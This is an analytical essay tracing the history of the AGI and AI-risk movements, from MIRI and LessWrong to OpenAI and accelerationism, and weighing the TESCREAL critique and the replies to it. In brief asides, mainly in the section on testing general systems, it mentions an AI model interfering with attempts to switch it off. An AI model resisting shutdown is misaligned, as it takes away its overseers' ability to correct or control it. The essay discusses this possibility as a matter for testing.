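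Accounts of the institute's original purpose conflict. MIRI says it aimed to accelerate progress towards AI smarter than humans. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, says the founding mission was to "help humanity prepare" for the moment when machines overtake people. The online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* takes its version from the institute's tax returns: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky's messages from 2000 best fit MIRI's own account. That account also gains some credibility from being awkward for an organisation that now wants AI stopped, though a story of conversion can be useful to a campaigner.

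Yudkowsky had assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. If so, building a superintelligence quickly would be the kindest thing anyone could do. Between 2000 and 2003 he decided that the assumption was false and that a machine's designers would have to give it good goals deliberately. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the goals and mental architecture he thought would make a machine benevolent, and analysed how its psychology might differ from a person's. The Singularity Institute had gained charitable status that April. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, published Yudkowsky's announcement as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. In it he added that the Singularity Institute was "beginning to evangelize Friendly AI" to other projects.

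At this stage Yudkowsky still wanted to build the machine. The institute's stated aims moved away from that over two decades:

| Period | Stated aim |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| From 2007 | Develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AGI |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and support a research community |
| 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits the world, and build it "as necessary" |
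| Now | Stop AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem |

The institute once thought that a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce, because the benefits and competitive advantages were too tempting. By 2023 it had largely lost hope that researchers would find a technical solution in time, and it began to campaign for an international agreement to halt progress.

This history counts against the claim that transhumanist hopes produced the fear. Yudkowsky had those hopes while he was trying to hasten superintelligence, and he kept them after he came to fear it, so they can't explain the change by themselves. He also gave up a conclusion that he had wanted to be true. But he changed his mind by reasoning about hypothetical machines, since no system in 2001 was nearly capable enough to test. He also remained convinced that superintelligence was possible, perhaps within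 a few decades, and would matter more than anything else. A critic can accept this account of the institute's turn and still attribute that conviction to ideology.

### The term AGI

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, made the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a Foresight Institute conference paper warning about war. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. He added that they would not have to be conscious. OpenAI's definition, two decades later, has the same practical emphasis.

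Gubrud worried mainly about microscopic machines that could copy themselves and then manufacture weapons. If each generation doubles the number of machines, a country that starts one generation late has half as many as its rival, so every government has a reason to start first. AI would add to the danger by replacing soldiers and engineers, who get tired, go home and sometimes refuse to fight. Gubrud knew Vinge's argument that machines might escape human control, but he was more afraid that hostile countries might each have such machines. He wanted governments to build a single international security system before the technology arrived.

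Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. He asked friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned only some years later that Gubrud had already used the term in a paper.

Goertzel preferred "artificial general intelligence" to Ray Kurzweil's "strong AI" because "strong AI" implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and because philosophers already used it for the idea that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" also recalled the general factor that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel had doubts about the word "general", though, because no real system will be good at everything.

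He misremembers some dates. He dates the book to 2005, while IBM dates it to 2007, and he puts the second AGI conference in 2010, a year late. These mistakes are small, but much of the movement's early history depends on recollections like his.

### Two meetings in May 2006

In May 2006, the people who talked about the singularity and the people who wanted to build AGI held separate meetings a week apart. *Seminal singularity and AGI events* (2006), an observer's comparison of the two, treated them as separate movements. It criticized individuals for working in isolation, especially on the singularity side, without even a common vocabulary, and theorists for being reluctant to act.

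The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. According to its press release, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, moderated it with the Singularity Institute's director. Thiel had recently matched donations to the institute and joined its board of advisers. The sponsors included his hedge fund and the Stanford Transhumanist Association. Kurzweil gave the keynote, and Bostrom, More, Drexler and Yudkowsky spoke. People from outside the movement also spoke, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who appeared as a life-size projection from Maine.

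McKibben's presence on that programme makes it hard to infer a shared ideology from it. Todd Davies, a host from Stanford, noted in the press release that some people wanted to hasten the singularity and others thought it unlikely or dangerous. The topics were also more hopeful than the speakers' later reputations would suggest. Bostrom, for example, asked whether superintelligence could reduce other risks to humanity, such as war with advanced nanotechnology.

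The AGI researchers met near Washington on 20 and 21 May. KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006) quotes the organisers' view that AI was ready to move from specialised "narrow AI" to human-level intelligence. The speakers included academics and an IBM researcher. The proceedings, indexed in dblp's *AGI 2006*, include rival designs for thinking machines and Legg and Marcus Hutter's survey of definitions of intelligence. Yudkowsky joined a panel on how to "ensure responsible AGI", which takes up seven of the book's 293 numbered pages. A panel on the bottlenecks and how soon AGI would come takes up eleven.

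The builders soon had a regular conference. Goertzel announced the 2008 meeting on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and transhumanism, in *Artificial General Intelligence 2008 Conference* (2007), and welcomed non-academics. The University of Memphis hosted it in March 2008. The organisers accepted 49 of 66 papers, and more than 130 people attended, according to AGI-08's website (2008). More than 60 went to a workshop on social and ethical implications, where the AI researcher Hugo de Garis spoke on "The Artilect War", his prediction that people will fight over whether to build godlike machines. The *Conference Schedule* (2009) for the next meeting, AGI-09, lists a talk by the logician Selmer Bringsjord called "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All".

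The same organization even employed both people trying to build AGI and people worried about it. The Singularity Institute made Goertzel its director of research in 2007. The next year it helped his company, Novamente, start OpenCog, an open-source project to build a thinking machine, and Google paid for eleven summer interns to work on it. Goertzel worked with the institute on OpenCog until 2010. He still runs the AGI conferences. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*, Shapira introduces him as "generally optimistic about AGI" before arguing with him about whether it will lead to doom.

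### LessWrong and effective altruism

Yudkowsky had told the SL4 mailing list in April 2003 that the institute needed bright programmers, and that he planned a book about rationality to attract talent. The book began as a long series of essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson started in 2006. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson spent several weeks on the blog debating how suddenly an AI could surpass everyone else. In February 2009, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, where readers could also write posts.

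LessWrong taught people to notice their biases and brought recruits to MIRI. MIRI describes the essays as part of Yudkowsky's efforts to build a field, and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that many of MIRI's visiting fellows first came across the institute on LessWrong. At least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 had found it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

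None of this was secret, but many of the converts had learned how to evaluate arguments from the same man whose argument they were considering, so their judgment may not have been fully independent.

Effective altruism mostly began elsewhere. In 2007, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left a hedge fund to start GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to persuade people to give a tenth of their income to fight poverty. Ord later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, alongside the Extropians' intellectual heirs. Evans's family tree therefore explains the movement's later interest in AI better than it explains its origins.

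Karnofsky was at first sceptical of the Singularity Institute, and he questioned its staff in February 2011. That spring he corresponded about it with Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype and one of its donors. A young scientist named Dario Amodei joined their first phone call. In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong of the institute's speculative approach and lack of measurable results. He later co-founded Open Philanthropy, which in 2016 made the first of several grants to MIRI. Readers can cite the grants as evidence of a closed circle or the critique as evidence of open criticism. The dates alone don't show whether the institute's work had improved or Karnofsky had come to think more like its staff.

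### The companies

After naming AGI, Legg tried to build it. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. That August he and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, and they used the trip to meet Thiel, whose venture fund became DeepMind's first major investor. Tallinn also invested, and in the same winter he was matching other people's donations to the Singularity Institute.

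Two of the institute's main backers were therefore paying both for warnings about AGI and for an attempt to build it. They may have been hedging, may simply have liked the subject, or may have wanted the first builders to be people who understood the danger. The payment records are consistent with any of these motives. Tallinn has described his AI investments as a way to get some influence over safety, and Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century.

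By 2011 the movement's influence was obvious enough for the Singularity Institute to advertise it. The institute's strategic plan that year quoted the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's complaint that singularity ideas had "tremendous currency in Silicon Valley".

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which worried Elon Musk. In January 2015 he attended a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico that the Future of Life Institute and MIRI had helped to organise. In February Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May Altman emailed Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. The email became public years later, through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman explains his reasoning directly in it, though he also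 wanted Musk's money when he wrote it.

They launched OpenAI with several others that December. In their founding announcement, they wrote that it was hard to picture how much good human-level AI might do, or how much harm if people built or used it badly. *The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, quotes this as evidence that enthusiasts and "fearmongering" about extinction both support a vision of AI with supreme powers. AI Now is right that the hope and the fear appeared together from the start. But people who really expected a powerful technology would also write such a sentence, so it doesn't show whether the fear was sincere.

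In 2021 Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They had left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its leaders about safety and how to commercialise the technology. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, ten years after the phone call about the Singularity Institute.

Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent and probably exaggerated. Still, the argument that had frightened Yudkowsky, that superintelligence is coming and its first makers will decide how it turns out, also gave ambitious people a reason to build it. Those who accept this argument may want to be first because they trust nobody else's judgement, or want everyone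 to stop because they think nobody can make it safe. The two groups disagree far more about how hard it is to make AGI safe, and about their own competence, than about how important AGI is.

### The accelerationists

Effective accelerationism appeared after these companies, in reaction to people who worried about the risks of AGI. Its earliest known document is a newsletter from May 2022 by four people using pseudonyms. One of them, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name is a play on effective altruism, and its followers call their opponents "doomers" and "decels". They mostly regard the risk of extinction from AGI as negligible, and expect competition among many AGIs to control it better than regulators could. In 2023 the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan added "e/acc" to their social media profiles.

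Verdon and his co-founders argue from thermodynamics that the universe tends to increase entropy and that life helps it do this. They conclude that a civilisation should spread and use ever more energy, and they see AGI as the means. The British philosopher Nick Land also influenced them. He had long welcomed the prospect of capitalism and machines overrunning human society.

Torres classes the accelerationists as an extension of the TESCREAL bundle, and their attitude has a precedent among the Extropians. Max More devised a "Proactionary Principle" in favour of innovation and called the opposing precautionary principle "disastrous". Yudkowsky once agreed that faster was better, and in 2000 he was planning how to deal with people who would try to stop him.

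## Tracing the ideas to transhumanism and eugenics

*The TESCREAL bundle*, a paper by Gebru and Torres published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, is the most ambitious attempt to use the movement's history against it. Gebru and Torres studied writings by the movement's leaders, journalists' reports on its projects and finances, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism to find out which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. Eugenics was a movement to improve humanity by controlling who had children. California sterilised some 20,000 people against their will under eugenic programmes between 1909 and 1979.

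### The argument of the paper

The historical argument has four premises:

1. Seven ideologies share so many people, funders and ideas that they form a single bundle.
2. Transhumanism is the core of the bundle, and it descends from twentieth-century eugenics.
3. The eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes, including racism and contempt for disabled people, remain widespread in the bundle's communities.
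4. People who hold these ideologies made AGI a goal and pay for much of the work.

Gebru and Torres conclude that the AGI race is a vehicle for eugenic ideals, and that the systems companies build in pursuit of AGI already harm marginalised people. They allow that many people who work on AGI don't hold these ideals, since their claim is about the worldviews that drive the race.

DAIR presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal. Gebru and Torres regard warnings of apocalypse as closely tied to promises of utopia. Both assume an immensely powerful machine, and a company can cite either as a reason why it should be the one to build it. The paper could therefore be right about where the goal came from and still leave open whether AGI would be dangerous.

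Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* goes through the paper's account of each ideology and the link it draws to eugenics:

| Ideology | What its followers believe | Alleged link to eugenics |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become "posthuman" | Julian Huxley, who popularised the word, led the British Eugenics Society |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan should grow without limit, with free markets in charge | Posts on the mailing list ranked races by intelligence |
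| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon cause a rupture in history | Bostrom worried in 2002 about "dysgenic pressures" |
| Cosmism | AIs and uploaded minds should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Goertzel aimed to create a "transhuman AGI" |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI matters enormously | Members dwell on IQ, and leading figures cite the race theorist Charles Murray |
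| Effective altruism | Calculation shows how to do the most good | One organisation tested a scoring system that favoured people with high IQs |
| Longtermism | The far future matters more than nearly anything happening today | Bostrom wrote that a giant massacre could be a small misstep for mankind |

Two of these links don't involve eugenics. Goertzel's plan to build humanity's successor may be alarming, but it wouldn't require ranking or breeding people. Bostrom's remark about massacres concerns how small a catastrophe looks on a cosmic scale.

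The definitions are also stronger than some followers would accept. The philosophers MacAskill and Hilary Greaves did argue in 2019 that, when comparing actions, we can often ignore their effects over the first hundred or even thousand years. But many longtermists believe only that the far future is one of the most important considerations in ethics, and someone can believe that while spending most of their money on malaria nets.

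### From Galton to the Extropians

Francis Galton argued in 1869 that people inherit their abilities, and that "judicious marriages" over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted the "fit" to have more children and the "unfit" to have fewer or none. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics and date its decline to the 1970s. They argue that a second wave began in the 1990s because genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. Parents and individuals would choose the improvements, instead of the state imposing them. Gebru and Torres consider the TESCREAL bundle an example of this second wave.

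The biologist Julian Huxley, a committed eugenicist, popularised the term "transhumanism". According to the University of Fribourg, he continued to promote eugenics after the Second World War and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In a 1957 essay he wrote that "the human species can, if it wishes, transcend itself", partly by controlling heredity, and he called this belief transhumanism. Some accounts get the dates wrong, though this does not affect the link to eugenics. Torres has dated the essay to 1950, and Globaia at one point says Huxley developed the idea during his presidency, which began two years after the essay.

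Huxley was also the first director-general of UNESCO, a founding member of the World Wildlife Fund and the first president of the British Humanist Association. People do not treat his role in the World Wildlife Fund as evidence that conservation is a eugenic project. A critic can fairly reply that controlling heredity was part of what Huxley meant by transhumanism but had nothing to do with conservation. That reply depends on what the idea contains rather than who promoted it, so the critic then has to look at what transhumanists advocate now.

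The evidence of descent is also weaker after Huxley. His essay appeared thirty-one years before the Extropy Institute was founded in 1988, and the two mainly share the word "transhumanism" and the hope behind it. Others trace the movement's origins differently. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) begins with ceremonial burial and the ancient desire to escape human limits, a more flattering ancestry. Torres later added nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism to the movement's origins.

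Transhumanists such as Goertzel helped to revive the ambition to build a general thinking machine, but they did not invent it. The 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched AI as a field, written two years before Huxley's essay, already aimed at machines capable of "the most advanced human thought activities". The philosopher Seth Lazar has complained that the TESCREAL account leaves out many other strands in the history of AI, and this is an important one.

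Whether transhumanists support eugenics depends partly on what the word means. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, written mostly by Bostrom, condemns the coercion of the old eugenics programmes and rejects their racial and class assumptions. Bostrom also favours letting parents choose among embryos, including for some traits unrelated to disease, which bioethicists sometimes call "liberal eugenics". Serious objections include that this would widen inequality or imply to disabled people that the world would be better without them. Neither the label "eugenics" nor the fact that fertility clinics in Britain and the United States already screen embryos settles whether those objections are right.

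### The Bostrom email and other evidence

In 1996 Bostrom was a 23-year-old student at the London School of Economics. In a thread on the Extropians' mailing list about offensive styles of communication, he wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites". He said he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and explained that he meant average IQ. He complained that most people would hear it as an expression of hatred, which he spelled out using a racial slur.

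Torres found the email decades later and wrote to the participants to check that it was genuine. Bostrom heard that someone was searching the archive and published *Apology for an Old Email* on 9 January 2023. He "completely" repudiated the message, called the slur repulsive and said that he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He denied supporting eugenics in the common sense of the term. He attributed some differences in cognitive ability to unequal access to education, nutrition and health care. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise, and he left the question to others.

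In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres read that last answer as a refusal to withdraw the original claim. Some effective altruists were also unhappy. *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, the post that shared the apology on their forum, said that Bostrom might still hold these views "to some degree" and was mainly trying to limit the damage. In August 2023 an investigation by Oxford University, where he worked, concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Many critics wanted the apology to say that the claim was false, which it does not.

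If this email were the only evidence, it would show little about a movement. Torres has more, and some of it is recent:

- In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed the possibility that less intellectually gifted people might have more children and lower humanity's average ability. He and his colleague Anders Sandberg repeated in 2017 that IQ and fertility are negatively correlated in many modern societies.
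- Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu took data linking IQ to poverty and crime from *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book by Murray and Richard Herrnstein.
- In a leaked email, Scott Alexander called "human biodiversity", the view that groups differ in traits such as intelligence for genetic reasons, "probably partially correct".
- Extropians at MIT told new students in a pamphlet that the average woman there, and the average student from an under-represented minority, was less intelligent than their peers.

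These examples vary in strength. The passage in the 2002 paper adds that IQ scores had been rising, and that human evolution is too slow to matter before other developments make the question irrelevant. Torres also quotes a ten-part eugenics programme that Yudkowsky sketched in 2012, but acknowledges that it was a fictional exercise. Some Extropians objected at the time, both to Bostrom and to a member who wanted the races to live apart. As R. U. Sirius remarks in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres's case relies heavily on Bostrom.

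Still, the evidence shows that several of the movement's most respected thinkers have taken hereditary explanations of intelligence seriously, and that their colleagues went on respecting them. It can't show how common such views are, because Torres searched thirty years of mailing lists, blogs and books for offensive statements and would have found a dozen whether 2% or 60% of members agreed with them. Torres acknowledges that some effective altruists and longtermists do not hold these views.

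The evidence also doesn't show that the attitudes came from the old eugenicists. According to the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they survive "as a result" of the movement's roots. But Bostrom attributed his opinion in 1996 to things he had read, and *The Bell Curve* had become a bestseller two years earlier. Someone could have formed the same opinion from popular books without ever hearing of Huxley. To tell whether the attitudes came from the movement's roots or the surrounding culture, a researcher would have to compare transhumanists with similar people, such as other male graduate students of the 1990s, and nobody has reported such a comparison.

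### How far the beliefs go together

Several leaders took part in more than one of these movements. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both posted to the Extropians' list, and Bostrom also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and helped to found longtermism. Goertzel took part in the Extropian movement and later wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. Funding also connects the organisations. Anthropic raised 704 million dollars in its first year, 500 million of it from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then the most famous effective altruist and was later convicted of fraud.

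Some of the financial links are weaker than they look. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI. Although that is a real connection, a reader who saw only the heading would think Open Philanthropy had funded Musk's company.

Torres's definitions make the overlap look larger than it may be. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig in June 2023, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later applies the word to anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. The second definition is much easier to meet, especially as Torres also describes Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on transhumanism, so every Extropian would be linked to at least two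 of the ideologies.

Gebru has used the label even more loosely. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes a tweet in which she said that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle because he had written about "rogue AI" and prominently cited people like Bostrom. If warning about rogue AI makes someone a TESCREAList, then everyone who warns about it is a TESCREAList by definition, and the ideology can't explain why they do so.

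At least one supposed line of descent, from rationalism to effective altruism, fits the record badly. Effective altruism mostly began separately, and the two communities grew together later, although Torres suggests that it is what happens when rationalists turn to ethics. Both communities like calculation and dislike sentimentality about charity, so it is easy to assume wrongly that one produced the other.

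Cosmism is the oddest inclusion in the bundle. The theory implies that Oliver Habryka of LessWrong would associate with cosmists, but he has said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist". Torres calls Extropianism mostly defunct but includes it for its legacy.

The most careful reply is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, by the writer Ozy Brennan. Brennan thinks the concept is useful for explaining what people in Silicon Valley take for granted when they argue. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen thinks that delay costs lives, yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon get very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech,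 but who are still separate parties.

Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these ideas as though they held the rest. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Some work to prevent engineered pandemics and donate a fifth of their salary for malaria nets. Effective altruists joke about when to get off "the crazy train", meaning when to stop following an argument towards stranger conclusions, and they stop at different points.

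These examples show that a person can hold some of these beliefs without the others, but they don't show how common this is. A list of leaders doesn't show it either, because its compilers picked people who were prominent in several of the communities. To find out, someone would have to survey a random sample of one community about each of the other ideologies.

Brennan and Torres agree more than either admits. Both think that doomers and accelerationists share a set of assumptions, which Torres calls a worldview and Brennan calls the premises of a conversation. Torres's version still has some force after Brennan's correction, because premises that nobody disputes may be false, and fierce disagreement about everything else can hide this from the participants. An outsider who hears only Yudkowsky and Andreessen might reasonably conclude that the only open question is whether superintelligence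 will kill us or solve our problems. The remedy is to examine each of the shared premises, some of which are factual and some moral.

Brennan thinks the real disagreement over priorities is also factual. Ord estimates that climate change has a one in a thousand chance of causing human extinction. A longtermist who knew of no greater threat would have to consider banning aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for that because they believe AI is much more likely to kill everyone, and anyone who thinks AI might do so within thirty years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. But later in the essay Brennan claims that the dispute is "entirely and exclusively" about which utopia to build, and accuses Torres of rejecting technological progress altogether. This contradicts the earlier diagnosis and uses against Torres the same kind of argument Brennan had objected to. Brennan also never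 discusses eugenics, so the essay weakens the claim that there is a bundle but doesn't address the evidence about race and IQ.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh defend transhumanism from the left. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, and Sennesh is a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they agree with some of the criticism of the TESCREAL ideologies and of the billionaires who fund them. But they argue that each ideology has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore, and that some of the ideologies' tenets are incompatible. The Extropians, for instance, wanted free markets to steer the future and thought pessimism was self-fulfilling. A socialist who wants governments to help everyone live longer can reject both ideas and still be a transhumanist.

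Hughes and Sennesh go too far in calling the theory a conspiracy theory, since the shared mailing lists and donations are on the public record and can be explained without a secret plan. Their better point is that left-wing transhumanism exists, so transhumanism alone does not determine a person's politics or attitude to race. They also worry that wholesale condemnation will discourage the left from thinking about new technology just when it needs to. They were still making the case in November 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, where the hosts asked them about the limits of "bourgeois futurism".

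Torres has since restated the theory in stronger terms. The 2023 article treated ideology as one part of the explanation and Microsoft's and Google's pursuit of profit as the other. In *TESCREAL*, a later chapter for a reference work, Torres writes that the AGI race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". Legg, Hassabis and Altman talked about transforming the world before there was much money in AGI, which supports Torres's account of how the race began. The theory is less plausible as an explanation of why a large company spends billions on AI today.

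### Testing a system with no defined job

Gebru and Torres's engineering argument is separate from this history. Engineers test a product against the job it is supposed to do. They argue that nobody can design appropriate tests for AGI because it is supposed to do any job.

Suppose a hospital wants a program to read chest X-rays. A tester runs it on 1,000 X-rays picked at random from the kind the hospital will use, and it makes no serious mistakes. By a standard rule of thumb, the tester can be 95% confident that the program will make serious mistakes on fewer than three in 1,000 such X-rays. This works only because the tester knew which X-rays to sample from. If people will use a system for anything that occurs to them, the tester has no such collection to sample, and can't infer from 1,000 successes a maximum failure rate for tasks the tester never thought of.

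Globaia cites Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects ranging from crushed glass to antisemitism. If Meta had made a narrower promise, its testers would have had something definite to check.

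This problem is different from the lack of agreement on what AGI means, though the paper's supporters sometimes conflate the two. Even if every company adopted OpenAI's definition, testers would still face a system with an endless range of uses. And people can examine a particular model whether or not it deserves to be called AGI.

The argument also proves less than its broadest wording suggests. Testers can check whether a model will help someone make a weapon, or interfere with attempts to switch it off, without listing everything else it might do. One bad result shows that the model is dangerous, but even a hundred good ones don't show that it is safe. A hospital can also test a general model on its own X-rays before relying on it. So testing can establish that such a model is fit for a particular use, or unfit for any, but not that it is safe in general. Gebru and Torres sensibly conclude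 from this that companies should build systems with a well-defined purpose.

This argument strengthens the case for fearing AI. If companies are building extremely capable systems that nobody can certify as safe, there is more reason to worry, though this does not show that such systems would kill everyone. A reader who accepts the whole paper therefore has reason both to distrust the people who warn about AGI and to think that AGI is dangerous.

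The strength of the argument does not depend on Huxley, and neither does the paper's evidence about present harms. Workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, which would be wrong regardless of what the company's founders had read in the 1990s.

### What ancestry can show about a forecast

A person deciding how much to worry about a disaster can multiply how likely it is by how bad it would be. The ideologies that Gebru and Torres criticise have a large and obvious effect on the second number. Bostrom imagined a 1% chance that the future could contain 10^52 digital lives. On that assumption, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10^30 lives in expectation:

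0.01 × 10^52 × 10^−20 = 10^30.

Someone who reasons this way could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today, and Torres is right to ask what such a person would rule out.

But the calculation only estimates the value of a tiny reduction in risk, not the size of the risk itself. People also have reason to care about the risk without counting the 10^52 lives, since a 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths. Brennan adds that people who work on AI risk generally expect powerful AI within decades, and that no significant number of them have rearranged their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance.

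A community's roots in eugenics could therefore be good evidence about its values. If its leading members think cleverer people's lives are worth more, the public should know this before letting them decide what an AI should aim for or who should control it. Such a belief would be a strong reason to keep those decisions out of their hands, though they could still be right that AI is dangerous.

Values can still influence a forecast indirectly, for example by directing attention. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people that, according to Globaia's account of the paper, gave low marks to those working on poverty or climate change and the highest to those working on AI. An organisation that rewards people in this way will produce more research on AI risk whether the risk is large or small, so the number of its warnings is poor evidence of the risk, though any one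 of them may contain a good argument.

The most promising way to connect the movement's ancestry to its claims about risk is through the idea of intelligence. If the movement inherited the eugenicists' belief that intelligence is one measurable quantity, and that whoever has more of it deserves to rule or naturally will, that belief could lead it to overestimate what a clever machine could do. Torres points out that eugenicists helped to develop IQ tests, and argues that no single number can capture intelligence. But Galton also gave statisticians correlation and regression, which researchers now use to measure racial discrimination, so people can use a tool without sharing its inventor's purposes. Anyone who suspects that the idea of intelligence misleads the forecasters has to show where. As Alexander told Pinker, the case for alarm doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence.

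Ideology matters most in the definition of existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition includes anything that permanently prevents humanity from achieving its potential, which he and many longtermists expect to include becoming posthuman. By that definition, a world where ten billion people lived contentedly for a million years without changing their nature might count as a catastrophe, though most people would disagree. A cosmist might be pleased if digital minds peacefully replaced humanity, while most parents would call that extinction. When a longtermist puts the chance of existential catastrophe at one in six, it matters how much of that figure is the risk of people dying or losing control, and how much is the risk of losing a future that the listener never wanted.

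*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, in turn traces Gebru and Torres's talk of millenarian fantasies to Christian theologians and ideologists of the early and middle twentieth century, who were arguing about determinism and whether people could bring on the kingdom of God by their own efforts. If that is accurate, it may explain why the criticism sounds the way it does. But it is irrelevant to whether Bostrom wrote the email, just as Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society is irrelevant to whether a machine would resist being switched off.

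## Readings of AGI talk as religion, conspiracy theory and hype

Gebru and Torres looked for the origins of the AGI movement. Other critics compare what its members write and say with things that most readers already distrust, such as apocalyptic prophecy, conspiracy theories and sales talk. Like Torres's collection of old posts, these readings depend heavily on the choice of texts, so it matters how each critic chose them and whether the same method would also classify cancer research as a religion.

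### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who taught at Manhattan College, made the most detailed comparison with religion. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses, which are writings about God's coming overthrow of the present world. The writers feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to receive purified bodies so they can live in it. Geraci found the same features in popular science books about robots.

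Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compared the ideas of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with apocalyptic religion. Both men complained that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die within decades. They expected evolution, which takes God's place in the story, to produce machines far more intelligent than people, inevitably and soon. People would then copy their minds into machines, live for ever in cyberspace and bring back the dead by simulating them. Machine minds would spread through the universe and turn it into a vast thinking computer. Kurzweil doesn't seem to mind the comparison. He has described the work as a "spiritual quest", and he eventually conceded to a reporter that AI was his religion, according to TribLive.

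Geraci relied mainly on four books, two by Moravec and two by Kurzweil. They were a reasonable choice for studying how popular science shapes public discussion of robots, but all four look forward to a paradise. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects superintelligence to kill everyone, including the people who listened to him, unless governments stop its development. The ancient pattern, in which God saves the righteous, therefore fits the movement's hopes much better than its fears.

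Geraci also looked at a culture with different religions, which few critics of the movement have tried. In Japan, Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed early industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Japanese writers could welcome robots without promising that anyone would escape death. The contrast supports Geraci's claim that religion affects how people talk about machines. Showing that it also affects forecasts would require evidence that Japanese experts expect less of AI than American experts with the same technical knowledge.

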